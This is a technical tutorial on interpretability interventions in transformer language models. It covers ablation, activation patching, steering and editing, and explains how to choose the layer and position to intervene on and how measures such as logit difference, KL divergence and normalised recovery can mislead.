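# Choosing which layer of a neural network to intervene on, and measuring the effect

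## What an intervention changes and what has to be chosen

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. One of their main tools is the intervention, in which a researcher changes some activations while the network runs and compares the new output with the original. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a software library for such experiments, defines an intervention as an in-place change to activations that puts the model in a counterfactual state.

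Intervening on a network helps separate information it uses from information that is merely present. Wu and colleagues tested this on the language model Pythia-6.9B, using sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". A simple classifier trained on the activations predicted the pronoun's gender with 100% accuracy at almost every layer and token position. When they swapped a learned gender direction between sentences, it controlled the pronoun at fewer layers and positions.

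### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list that may contain hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel whose value at any depth is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. GPT-3, the paper's example of a large model, has 96 layers.

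Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward network). Writing $x_i^{l}$ for the residual stream at token position $i$ after layer $l$, the update is

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention}_i^{l} + \text{MLP}_i^{l}$$

Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head takes a weighted sum of the streams at position $i$ and all earlier positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at $i$. The heads in a layer work in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP block handles every position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the block's neurons. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) explains that many researchers interpret the block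 as a key–value store, in which the first matrix responds to patterns in the stream and the second supplies the content associated with them. A head, an MLP block or a neuron is a component, which is a part of a layer that an analyst can change on its own.

After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the stream at the final token position $n$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

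$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible tokens and had logits of 5 and 3, their probabilities would be 88% and 12%. Adding the same number to both logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) also point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. These equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling that modern models apply before each block. Interpretability papers often leave it out too, and the exact equalities below hold only without it.

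### Three ways to change an activation

A competent model continues the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the MLP block in layer 15 helps produce "Paris". The Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean prompt, because it produces the behaviour being studied, and the Colosseum prompt is the corrupted prompt, a matched prompt that doesn't produce that behaviour.

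Ablation replaces the block's output with an uninformative value, which can be chosen in several ways. Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros. It is the easiest to run, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary because nothing in training makes zero a neutral state for a component. Mean ablation inserts the block's average output over many prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses 20,000 samples and takes a separate mean for each token position. Resample ablation inserts the block's output on another prompt, chosen at random. That output does occur on real text, but it contains information specific to an unrelated prompt.

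If ablating the block lowers the probability of "Paris", the block was contributing something the answer needed, but not necessarily information about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the activations on such a prompt carry the information that the text is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that it concerns this landmark. Ablating a component can disturb any of these.

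Activation patching asks a narrower question. The procedure, in the order that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, runs as follows.

1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and save its activations.
2. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and overwrite the output of the layer-15 MLP block with the saved one.
3. Let the run finish, and compare the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" with those of the unpatched run.
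4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

Both prompts are in English and concern the location of a landmark, so the patch largely preserves those properties. A shift from "Paris" towards "Rome" therefore suggests that the block carries information about which landmark it is. The analyst can also patch in the opposite direction, from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, and see whether "Paris" returns. This tests whether the patched activation is enough to restore the answer, whereas the first patch tests whether the answer depends on it.

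Terminology varies. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for patching a corrupted activation into a clean run, while Ferrando and colleagues prefer "resample intervention" because the activation is replaced, not ablated. In practice, an ablation takes the replacement activation from a random prompt, while a patch takes it from a prompt the analyst chose for its contrast.

Steering adds to an activation and leaves the original value in place. The analyst subtracts the residual stream $h$ on one prompt from the stream on the other, at the same layer, to get a steering vector $v$, and adds a multiple of it during a later run:

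$$v = h(\text{Colosseum}) - h(\text{Eiffel Tower}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. With a single pair, the same site and $\alpha = 1$, adding $v$ to the Eiffel Tower run gives exactly $h(\text{Colosseum})$, so steering is equivalent to patching the residual stream. The two differ once the analyst raises $\alpha$, applies $v$ to new prompts, or averages over many pairs. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the two common methods. Activation Addition takes one pair and adds the vector at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs and adds the result at every position as the model generates text. Averaging over many French and Italian landmarks should remove most of what is specific to the Colosseum from the vector.

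### Why depth matters

Layers run in a fixed order, so a change at one layer cannot alter anything computed before it. It can reach the output in two ways. Suppose the analyst adds a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at the final token position after layer $l$. Because the final stream is a sum, the logits change by

$$\Delta z = \delta W_U + \sum_{c} \Delta c \, W_U$$

where the sum runs over all components $c$ in layers after $l$, and $\Delta c$ is the change in what each of them adds at that position. The first term is the direct effect of $\delta$. The second is everything that later layers do in response, which may amplify the change, turn it into something else or partly cancel it.

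If the intervention comes after the last layer, the second term vanishes, and the analyst is in effect adding numbers straight to the logits. If it comes near the input, the sum covers almost the whole network. A strong effect at a late site can therefore be easy to obtain and reveal little about how the model arrived at its answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found that restoring clean activations in the last layers at the last token had a strong effect in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they called this unsurprising. They considered a second group of strong effects to be the new finding, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name.

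Token position also matters, because a change at the token "Tower" can influence the next-token prediction only if an attention head in a later layer carries it to the final position. The same change made after the last layer has no effect on that prediction. Comparing layers at a fixed position therefore also varies how many later layers can carry the change to the final position.

Steering at an earlier layer leaves more of the network to act on the change, but it may also give the model more opportunity to undo it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds its vector at layer 40 so that half the network remains to act on it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that recover from steering, mainly Llama-3.3-70B. In that model, steering at layer 33 produced clearer examples of recovery than steering at layer 50. The paper hypothesizes that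 an earlier change leaves more computation in which to correct it, but acknowledges that choosing the layer after seeing favourable results could have introduced bias.

The effect of an intervention does not simply rise or fall with depth. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that on Llama-8B-Instruct, the same steering method did almost nothing at early layers, improved performance at layer 15, and lowered it below the unsteered model's at some other layers.

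### What the analyst has to fix

The site of an intervention is defined by its layer, component and token position. The analyst must also choose what to put there, which prompts to use, and how to measure the result.

| Choice | Options | In the Eiffel Tower example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | One layer, or a window of neighbouring layers | Layer 15 |
| Component | The whole residual stream, an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a direction within one of these | The MLP block's output |
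| Token position | One position, several, or all | The last token of "Eiffel Tower" |
| Replacement value or strength | Zero, a mean or a saved activation; for steering, a vector and its multiplier | The output saved from the Colosseum prompt |
| Prompts | The clean prompts and their corrupted partners | Matched landmarks in Paris and Rome |
| Measure | A logit, a probability, a distance between whole distributions, or a score for generated text | The logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" |

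The *pyvene* library makes most of these choices explicit. Wu and colleagues' first example sets three dimensions of an MLP output to zero at the third token in layer 0 of GPT-2, and the code has to specify each of these details. The user then receives the altered output and decides what measure to compute from it.

Even a short sentence has many possible intervention sites. To reproduce the GPT-2 XL experiment on "The Space Needle is in downtown", Wu and colleagues intervened on every combination of 48 layers, seven token positions and three kinds of component, for a total of 1,008 interventions. For the MLP and attention outputs, they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, as the original experiment did. A peak at layer 15 in a plot of those results therefore reflects the effect of restoring a window of layers centred near layer 15, rather than that layer alone.

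Some of the choices are easy to overlook. Papers number layers differently. Ferrando and colleagues write $x^l$ for the stream after layer $l$, whereas *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses the same symbol for the stream entering it. If "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum" split into different numbers of tokens, the analyst also has to decide which positions in the two prompts correspond. A steering vector involves two positions as well, the one it is extracted from and the one it is added to. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the two positions separate symbols and fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before running any test.

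Strength is hard to compare across layers because the typical length of the residual stream changes with depth, so the same $\alpha$ can be a large push at one layer and a slight one at another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also reports a relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer. In a hypothetical example, a vector of length 5 has a relative strength of 0.5 where the stream's typical length is 10, and 0.1 where it is 50. A comparison that holds $\alpha$ constant may measure this difference in scale as much as any difference in what the layers do.

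The choice of prompts determines which components patching can identify. Pairing a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with one about the Colosseum picks out components that respond to the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda show that pairing "The Colosseum is in" with its Italian translation would instead trace the language of the prompt, and pairing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would trace which attribute the model retrieves. The best layer to patch may differ between these pairs.

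### Locating, steering and editing

Researchers look for a layer to change for three purposes. Locating means finding the components that carry out a computation. Steering means changing the model's behaviour while it runs. Editing means permanently changing a stored fact. Zhang and colleagues observe that locating and steering often use mechanically similar operations but have different aims. For example, setting a neuron to zero can serve to diagnose its role or to suppress an unwanted behaviour.

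Editing changes the network's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, so it is not strictly an intervention on activations, but it still requires choosing a layer. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method of Meng and colleagues, relies on the key–value view of the MLP block. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME first computes a key $k$ by averaging, over several contexts, the neuron activations in the chosen layer at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". It then searches for a block output $v$ that leads the model to answer "Rome" while keeping its other predictions about the tower close to the original ones. Finally, it adjusts the block's second matrix $W$ so that $Wk = v$, while changing the matrix's outputs for other keys as little as possible. The edit persists in every later run, unlike a steering vector, which acts only while the analyst adds it.

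Success also means something different in each case. A locating experiment succeeds if the effect identifies the computation in question. *How Far Can You Steer?* judges steering by how much the behaviour changes while the model's other capabilities stay within set limits. Meng and colleagues judge an edit by whether it carries over to paraphrases of the fact and leaves unrelated facts alone. A layer could do well on one of these tests and poorly on another.

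Meng and colleagues found strong effects in the middle MLP blocks and took this as grounds for editing there. They also conjectured that any one of these blocks could store a given fact equally well. If so, a locating experiment can narrow an edit down to a range of layers, but it gives no reason to prefer the layer with the largest effect over its neighbours.

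## Measuring how far the output has moved

To measure an intervention's effect, the analyst compares the model's output with and without it. At each token position, an output is a list of logits (50,257 of them in GPT-2), and a measure reduces the two lists to one number. Some measures track only one or two tokens that the analyst picks in advance, while others compare the full lists. The two kinds of measure can rank the same pair of interventions in opposite orders.

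### An example with three tokens

Many interpretability experiments use prompts like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". Suppose the vocabulary held only "Mary", "John" and "the", and the model gave them logits of 5, 2 and 3. Intervention A raises the logit of "the" by 3 and doesn't change the logits of the names. Intervention B lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1 and raises the logit of "John" by 1.

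| | Original | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (Mary, John, the) | 5, 2, 3 | 5, 2, 6 | 4, 3, 3 |
| Probabilities | 84.4%, 4.2%, 11.4% | 26.5%, 1.3%, 72.1% | 57.6%, 21.2%, 21.2% |
| Logit difference, Mary minus John | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Log-probability of Mary | −0.17 | −1.33 | −0.55 |
| Rank of Mary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| KL(original‖new), in nats | 0 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| KL(new‖original), in nats | 0 | 1.01 | 0.25 |
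| Jensen–Shannon divergence, in nats | 0 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

A had no effect on the logit difference, while B removed two thirds of the model's preference for Mary over John. A had the larger effect on every other measure in the table.

### Following one or two tokens

The logit difference is the score of one chosen token minus the score of another:

$$\text{LD} = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{Mary}}}{p_{\text{John}}}$$

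The second equality holds because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, which cancels. The logit difference is therefore the log-odds between the two answers, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out. In the example, the odds of Mary against John stay at 20 to 1 after A and fall to 2.7 to 1 after B.

The logit difference does not change under A, and whether that is a flaw depends on what the analyst wants to know. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a hypothetical attention head that raises the logits of all names. The head helps the model produce a name but does not affect which one. Subtracting John's logit from Mary's removes the head's contribution, as an analyst studying the choice between the names would want. An analyst using the logit difference to check whether the intervention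 had disturbed the model at all would miss A completely.

The logit difference also suits the additive structure of a transformer. The final residual stream is a sum, so (normalisation aside) each component's direct contribution to the logit difference doesn't depend on what the others have already added. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this makes logits a more natural unit than probabilities, but note that the argument fails where a component's output depends on the logit difference so far.

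Many tasks have more than two candidate answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies models that state their confidence as one of ten classes, and compares the logit of the original class $y$ with the mean of the other nine:

$$z_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y} z_k, \qquad K = 10$$

Averaging works less well when several answers are right. If one of ten right answers has a logit of 8 and the other nine have 0, their mean is 0.8, although the first gets nearly all of the group's probability. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) considers the difference in means and finds it "not entirely satisfying". For a task where the model completes a span of years and any later year is correct, it adds up the probabilities of all the right answers and subtracts the total for the wrong ones. With this measure, changes common to both groups no longer cancel. In the three-token example,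 the probability of Mary minus that of John falls from 0.80 to 0.25 under A, even though A doesn't change the odds between the names.

The log-probability of a single answer depends on every logit in the vocabulary, through the sum in the softmax:

$$\ln p_{\text{Mary}} = z_{\text{Mary}} - \ln\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

A lowers the log-probability of "Mary" by 1.16 without changing Mary's own logit, because "the" now takes up a larger share of the softmax sum. The log-probability (or the probability itself) is the better measure of whether the model has become more or less likely to write "Mary". But it doesn't show whether the answer's logit rose or its rivals' logits fell, and the two may come from different mechanisms.

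Accuracy and rank discard more. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer has the highest logit, and rank is the answer's place in the order. When there is no right answer to check against, an analyst can count how often the top answer changes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* does this over $N$ trials. If $a_i$ is the model's top answer on trial $i$ before the intervention and $a_i'$ is its top answer afterwards, then

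$$\text{change rate} = \frac{\text{number of trials with } a_i' \neq a_i}{N}$$

### How these measures go wrong

Heimersheim and Nanda compare these measures on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". They plot each measure layer by layer for the same patching experiment, and the curves have different shapes.

The log-probability stops rising after layer 17. Once the right answer is the model's top guess, its log-probability is already near zero, the highest possible value, so further increases in the logit barely change it. Similarly, in the three-token example, raising Mary's logit from 5 to 10 adds 0.17 to its log-probability, while raising it from 10 to 15 adds about 0.001, even though the logit difference goes up by 5 both times.

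Probability saturates too, and it also exaggerates effects in the middle of its range. In the same plot, a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 appears as a jump in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Adding 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so an answer at 0.2% goes to 1.5%, and one at 27% goes to 73%. A plot of probability against layer may therefore show a sharp peak even when the contributions are spread fairly evenly across layers.

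Probability also can't fall below zero. If the corrupted prompt leaves the right answer with a probability of 3%, no patch can lower it by more than three percentage points, so a component that works against the right answer has little measurable effect. Zhang and Nanda found that this limit changes which components an experiment identifies. In GPT-2 small, probability missed one such attention head that both the logit difference and KL divergence detected.

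Rank and accuracy change only when the right answer's logit passes a competitor's. In Heimersheim and Nanda's plot, the rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, where its logit overtakes the last few competitors, and is flat elsewhere. In the three-token example, Mary leads "the" by 2. Suppose three components each contribute 1.5 to Mary's logit. Ablating any one of them leaves Mary ahead, so accuracy doesn't change and all three look irrelevant. If the lead were only 1, ablating any one would put "the" ahead, and each would look decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for exploring which components matter. They accept accuracy for confirming a finished hypothesis, when the question is often whether the model gets the answer right.

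The logit difference can rise when a patch merely damages the model, a weakness that the probability-based measures lack. On a corrupted prompt the model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so damage tends to lower that answer's logit and raise the difference. For example, if the corrupted run has logits of 2 for Mary and 5 for John, the difference is −3, and a patch that makes all logits equal raises it to 0. That is halfway to the original run's 3, even though the patch has restored nothing. The log-probability of Mary would instead fall, from perhaps −3 in the corrupted run to −10.8, because equal logits spread the probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary.

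Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating many measures at once, because the forward pass accounts for nearly all of the computation, and checking the logits of the individual answers whenever the logit difference changes. Where the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most. That seems right for two-answer tasks, provided the analyst also checks the two logits separately, since a rise in their difference could reflect either repair or damage.

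### Comparing whole distributions

KL divergence compares all the next-token probabilities. With $p$ for the original distribution and $q$ for the one after the intervention,

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p_w \ln\frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. It is often easier to compute from the changes in the logits. If the intervention changes the logit of token $w$ by $\Delta_w$, then

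$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \ln\sum_w p_w e^{\Delta_w} - \sum_w p_w\Delta_w$$

For A only "the" changes, by 3, and the formula gives

$$\ln(0.886 + 0.114\,e^{3}) - 0.114\times 3 = 1.157 - 0.343 \approx 0.81$$

For B, "Mary" changes by −1 and "John" by 1:

$$\ln(0.844\,e^{-1} + 0.042\,e + 0.114) - (-0.844 + 0.042) = -0.618 + 0.802 \approx 0.18$$

A and B rank differently under the two metrics because the logit difference measures only changes in the gap between the Mary and John logits. B changes only those two logits, and A changes neither. KL divergence measures any uneven change in the logits across the vocabulary, and A's change of 3 to a token with an 11% probability shifts the distribution more than B's changes of 1.

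For small changes, KL is approximately half the variance of $\Delta$, weighted by the original probabilities, so it grows with the square of the intervention's strength. Doubling a small steering strength roughly doubles the shift in the logit difference and quadruples KL. The two curves will therefore have different shapes when plotted against strength, even if nothing unusual is happening inside the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, account for this by using the square root of KL when they interpolate between steering strengths.

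KL is not symmetric. KL(original‖new) weights each token by its original probability, so it is large when the intervention suppresses something the model was likely to write. KL(new‖original) is large when the intervention makes the model likely to write something it would rarely have written before. Suppose an intervention raises a token's probability from 0.1% to 50%, and one other token holds the remaining probability. KL(original‖new) is then 0.69 and KL(new‖original) is 2.76. If the intervention instead lowers the token from 50% to 0.1%, the two values swap. Most work on interventions reports KL(original‖new), often without giving a reason, and this understates how much an intervention promotes previously unlikely outputs. When such outputs are a concern, KL(new‖original) is worth reporting too.

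In patching, the reference is normally the clean run. Zhang and Nanda define the effect of a patch as the amount by which it brings the distribution closer to the clean one:

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,p_{\text{corrupted}}) - \text{KL}(p_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,p_{\text{patched}})$$

Because KL is never negative, it counts every deviation from the reference, whether it helps or harms the task. This avoids a problem with the logit difference. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) explains that when an analyst keeps only some of a model's components and ablates the rest, the logit difference may be higher than in the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda trace such cases to components that work against the right answer. If an analyst ablates those components and keeps only half of the useful ones, this incomplete selection can look perfect on the logit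 difference, whereas KL would still show a gap.

However, KL also rises with changes other than the one being studied. An intervention that makes the model prefer "her" to "Mary" could have the same KL as one that makes it prefer "John". On prompts that a steering vector is supposed to affect, KL combines the intended and unintended changes in one number, so a high value may mean only that the steering worked.

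KL has practical problems as well. It has no upper limit, and a few tokens whose probability has collapsed can dominate it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, ran into numerical trouble with KL and used differences in probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

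$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. For small changes it is about a quarter of KL, and the values for A in the example are already close to that ratio (0.21 for Jensen–Shannon, 0.81 for KL). Near the maximum, its value differs little between a severe disturbance and a total one.

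Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w |p_w - q_w|$$

Total variation distance is the easiest of these measures to interpret because it equals the total probability that has moved from some tokens to others. A moved 61 percentage points to "the", and B moved 27 away from "Mary".

All of these measures weight tokens by how probable they are. If an intervention raises the probability of a dangerous or otherwise important token from one in a million to one in a thousand, total variation is only about 0.001 and KL in either direction is less than 0.01, even though the token's log-probability rises by 6.9. Analysts concerned about a rare output therefore have to specify it and track its probability directly.

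### Distances between later activations

An analyst can also measure the effect before it reaches the output, by comparing the residual stream at some later layer in the two runs. With $h$ for the original stream and $h'$ for the changed one, the usual quantities are the Euclidean distance, the same distance relative to the length of the stream, and the cosine similarity:

$$\lVert h'-h\rVert_2, \qquad \frac{\lVert h'-h\rVert_2}{\lVert h\rVert_2}, \qquad \cos(h,h') = \frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert_2\,\lVert h'\rVert_2}$$

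An analyst can use these measures to see whether a change grows or fades as it passes through the network. The relative form is safer for comparing layers, for the same reason that relative steering strength is. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between the two streams, so it stays at 1 if the stream doubles in length. It can also be misleadingly high when the two streams share one large coordinate. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, though their second coordinates are opposite.

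The main difficulty is that a large change in activations may have no effect on the output. After the last layer, a change affects the logit difference between two answers only through its component along one direction, the difference between the answers' unembedding vectors. For example, if the residual stream had two dimensions and this direction lay along the first, a change of (0, 10) would be ten times as long as a change of (1, 0) but would not change the logit difference.

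Distances between lists of logits are closer to the output, but they can be large even when no probability changes. Adding 1 to all 50,257 of GPT-2's logits, for example, gives a Euclidean distance of 224 and changes no probability. Subtracting the mean from each list of logits first removes this problem. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses the Euclidean length of the change in logits, and how much that length varies between contexts, as measures of steering. The paper also reports KL divided by the size of the effect, as a rough measure of how much the output distribution shifts per unit of steering. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the steering strength while the change in logits grows in proportion to it, so this ratio rises with strength even for the same vector. The ratio is therefore a fair comparison only between interventions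 with effects of similar size.

A narrower internal measure is often more informative than a distance. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring a particular head's attention to the right name, the activation of one important neuron, or the residual stream's component along a direction already known to carry particular information. Each of these tracks a specific step in the computation, but relies on the analyst having identified that step correctly.

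### Normalised recovery

A logit difference of 1 after a patch means little on its own. Patching has two natural points of reference, the clean run and the corrupted run, and analysts commonly report how much of the gap between them the patch closes. For any measure $M$,

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, then $R = (1+2)/(3+2) = 0.6$. $R$ is 0 when the patch leaves the logit difference at its corrupted value and 1 when it fully restores the clean value.

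Papers define zero differently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses "logit difference recovered" for the percentage of the intact model's logit difference that remains after ablation, without subtracting a corrupted baseline. By that definition, the same three numbers give 1/3, or 33%, so 60% in one paper and 33% in another could describe the same result. Zero then means the model gives both answers equal logits, and a negative value means it gives the wrong answer a higher logit.

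Either definition allows values above 1 and below 0. A score above 1 may reflect a real overshoot, and how to judge an overshoot depends on the aim. For this reason, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses two scores. One measures how much performance a selected set of components recovers, and the other measures how closely the set matches the full model.

Extreme values more often come from a small denominator. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for the connections inside Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that account for its answer to a single multiple-choice question, patching every other connection with values from a corrupted prompt. They measured the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. On one question the clean run scored −0.04, the corrupted run −0.16 and the selected connections 0.10. Because the clean and corrupted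 runs differed by only 0.12, a modest deviation produced a recovery of 2.15. On another question the corrupted prompt happened to help the model, so the clean run scored 0.17, the corrupted run 0.39, and the denominator was negative. The selected connections scored 0.09, which gave a recovery of 1.32. That looks like more than complete success, even though the selected connections favoured the right option less than either full run did.

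Wu and Barez replace the ratio with a bounded score:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{selected}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

This score is 0 on the first question and 0.68 on the second, and no single question can dominate an average. But it still depends on the denominator. The selected connections were 0.14 away from the clean run on the first question and 0.08 away on the second, a small absolute difference, yet their scores differ by 0.68.

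Wu, Tonin and Cevher examined the problem in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They scored selected sets of connections by $|1-R|$, where 0 is best. On one set of prompts testing whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular or plural subjects, most prompts scored close to 0 and one scored about 20. The extreme scores belonged to prompts where the clean and corrupted runs hardly differed. Before dividing by that difference, the gap between the selected connections and the full model was generally no larger on those prompts than on others, and tended to be smaller, so the bad scores came mostly from the division.

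When there are many prompts, the result depends on whether averaging or dividing comes first. If two prompts have clean–corrupted gaps of 5 and 0.1, and a patch moves their logit differences by 3 and 0.5, the separate recoveries are 0.6 and 5, which average 2.8. Adding first and then dividing gives 3.5/5.1, or 0.69. *The Validation Gap* (2025) averages the ratios of individual examples, which is more sensitive to small denominators. *A Implies B* (2024), which studies logical reasoning in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2, averages the logit differences first and divides once, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher recommend. Dividing once gives more weight to prompts on which the corruption made a large difference. A paper that does this should also report how many prompts have small or negative gaps, since the single ratio doesn't show them.

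### From one token to generated text

The measures so far apply to a single next-token prediction. Steering usually aims to change whole responses, and each way of extending these measures to longer text measures something slightly different.

The direct extension is to compute KL at every position and average. To do this the analyst feeds the same text to the original and the steered model and compares their predictions for each next token. If the original model wrote the text, the sum has an exact meaning. Writing $P$ and $Q$ for the two models' distributions over whole responses,

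$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\sum_{t}\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. Summing over positions and averaging over many sampled responses therefore estimates how far apart the two models are as writers of complete responses. If the text comes from somewhere else, such as a fixed dataset, the average still compares the two models' predictions on that text, but it no longer estimates how different their own responses would be.

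Averaging KL over positions can hide where the change occurs. *Steering Externalities* (2026) measured KL token by token on 125 instruction–response pairs in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, with steering vectors that push towards compliance or JSON output. KL was highest in the first few tokens of the response, where a chat model typically begins to refuse or agree, and then settled quickly. If a 100-token response had a KL of 2 at each of the first three tokens and 0.01 at the others, the average would be 0.07, which looks negligible.

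Fixed text can also conceal such a change because it determines how the response begins. If the text begins with a refusal, both models predict more refusal, although the steered model might have begun with "Sure" and never refused if it had written its own response. Letting each model write freely reveals this difference. After the first differing token, however, a position-by-position comparison mixes the effect of steering with the effect of continuing different text, so the analyst needs a score for each whole text.

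Perplexity is one such score. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

The steered model's perplexity on ordinary human text shows whether steering has made the model worse at predicting language in general. If the original model wrote the text, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' perplexities equals, on average, the mean KL per token, so the two measures give much the same information. Perplexity is much less trustworthy when measured on the steered model's own output, because text that repeats one phrase endlessly is very predictable and gets an excellent score.

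To separate side effects from the intended effect, Sadeghi and Becker compute KL on text that has nothing to do with the behaviour they are steering. They take a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and average KL at the next token after each sentence:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the predictions without and with steering. They run each steering direction at six strengths, fix a small budget for $K$, and measure how much each direction changes the behaviour at that budget. This prevents a direction from scoring higher just because it shifts the model's predictions more. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

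In one experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards admitting that they did not know an answer. On questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the steering direction raised the share of abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. A random direction with the same $K$ raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Two directions that disturb neutral text equally can therefore have very different effects on the task, and Sadeghi and Becker caution that equal $K$ need not mean equal disruption of the task either. $K$ also covers only the first token after each sentence, so it does not measure the effect over a longer passage.

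Multiple-choice questions avoid free text by limiting the model to a few answers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) records whether a patch gives the right option the highest logit of four, and how that option's logit changes relative to the mean of all four. The comparison with the mean detects components that help by lowering the logits of the wrong options. When answers are longer than one token, the analyst can compare their likelihoods. Sadeghi and Becker measure truthfulness by the margin between the true answer and the highest-scoring false one. Longer answers score lower unless the analyst adjusts for length, because their likelihood is a product of more probabilities. A model can also rank the options correctly but behave differently when it writes its own reply.

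The remaining method is to judge the text by reading it, and most recent work uses another language model to do this. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, did this on a large scale with Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered one behaviour at a time, such as concision or taking initiative, and scored every response on 67 behaviours. For each steering vector, they first found the range of strengths over which the text did not degenerate. For each of 96 prompts, they then generated four responses at each of five strengths within that range and fitted a straight line relating score to strength. The average slope multiplied by the width of the range gives the total change in score, in points.

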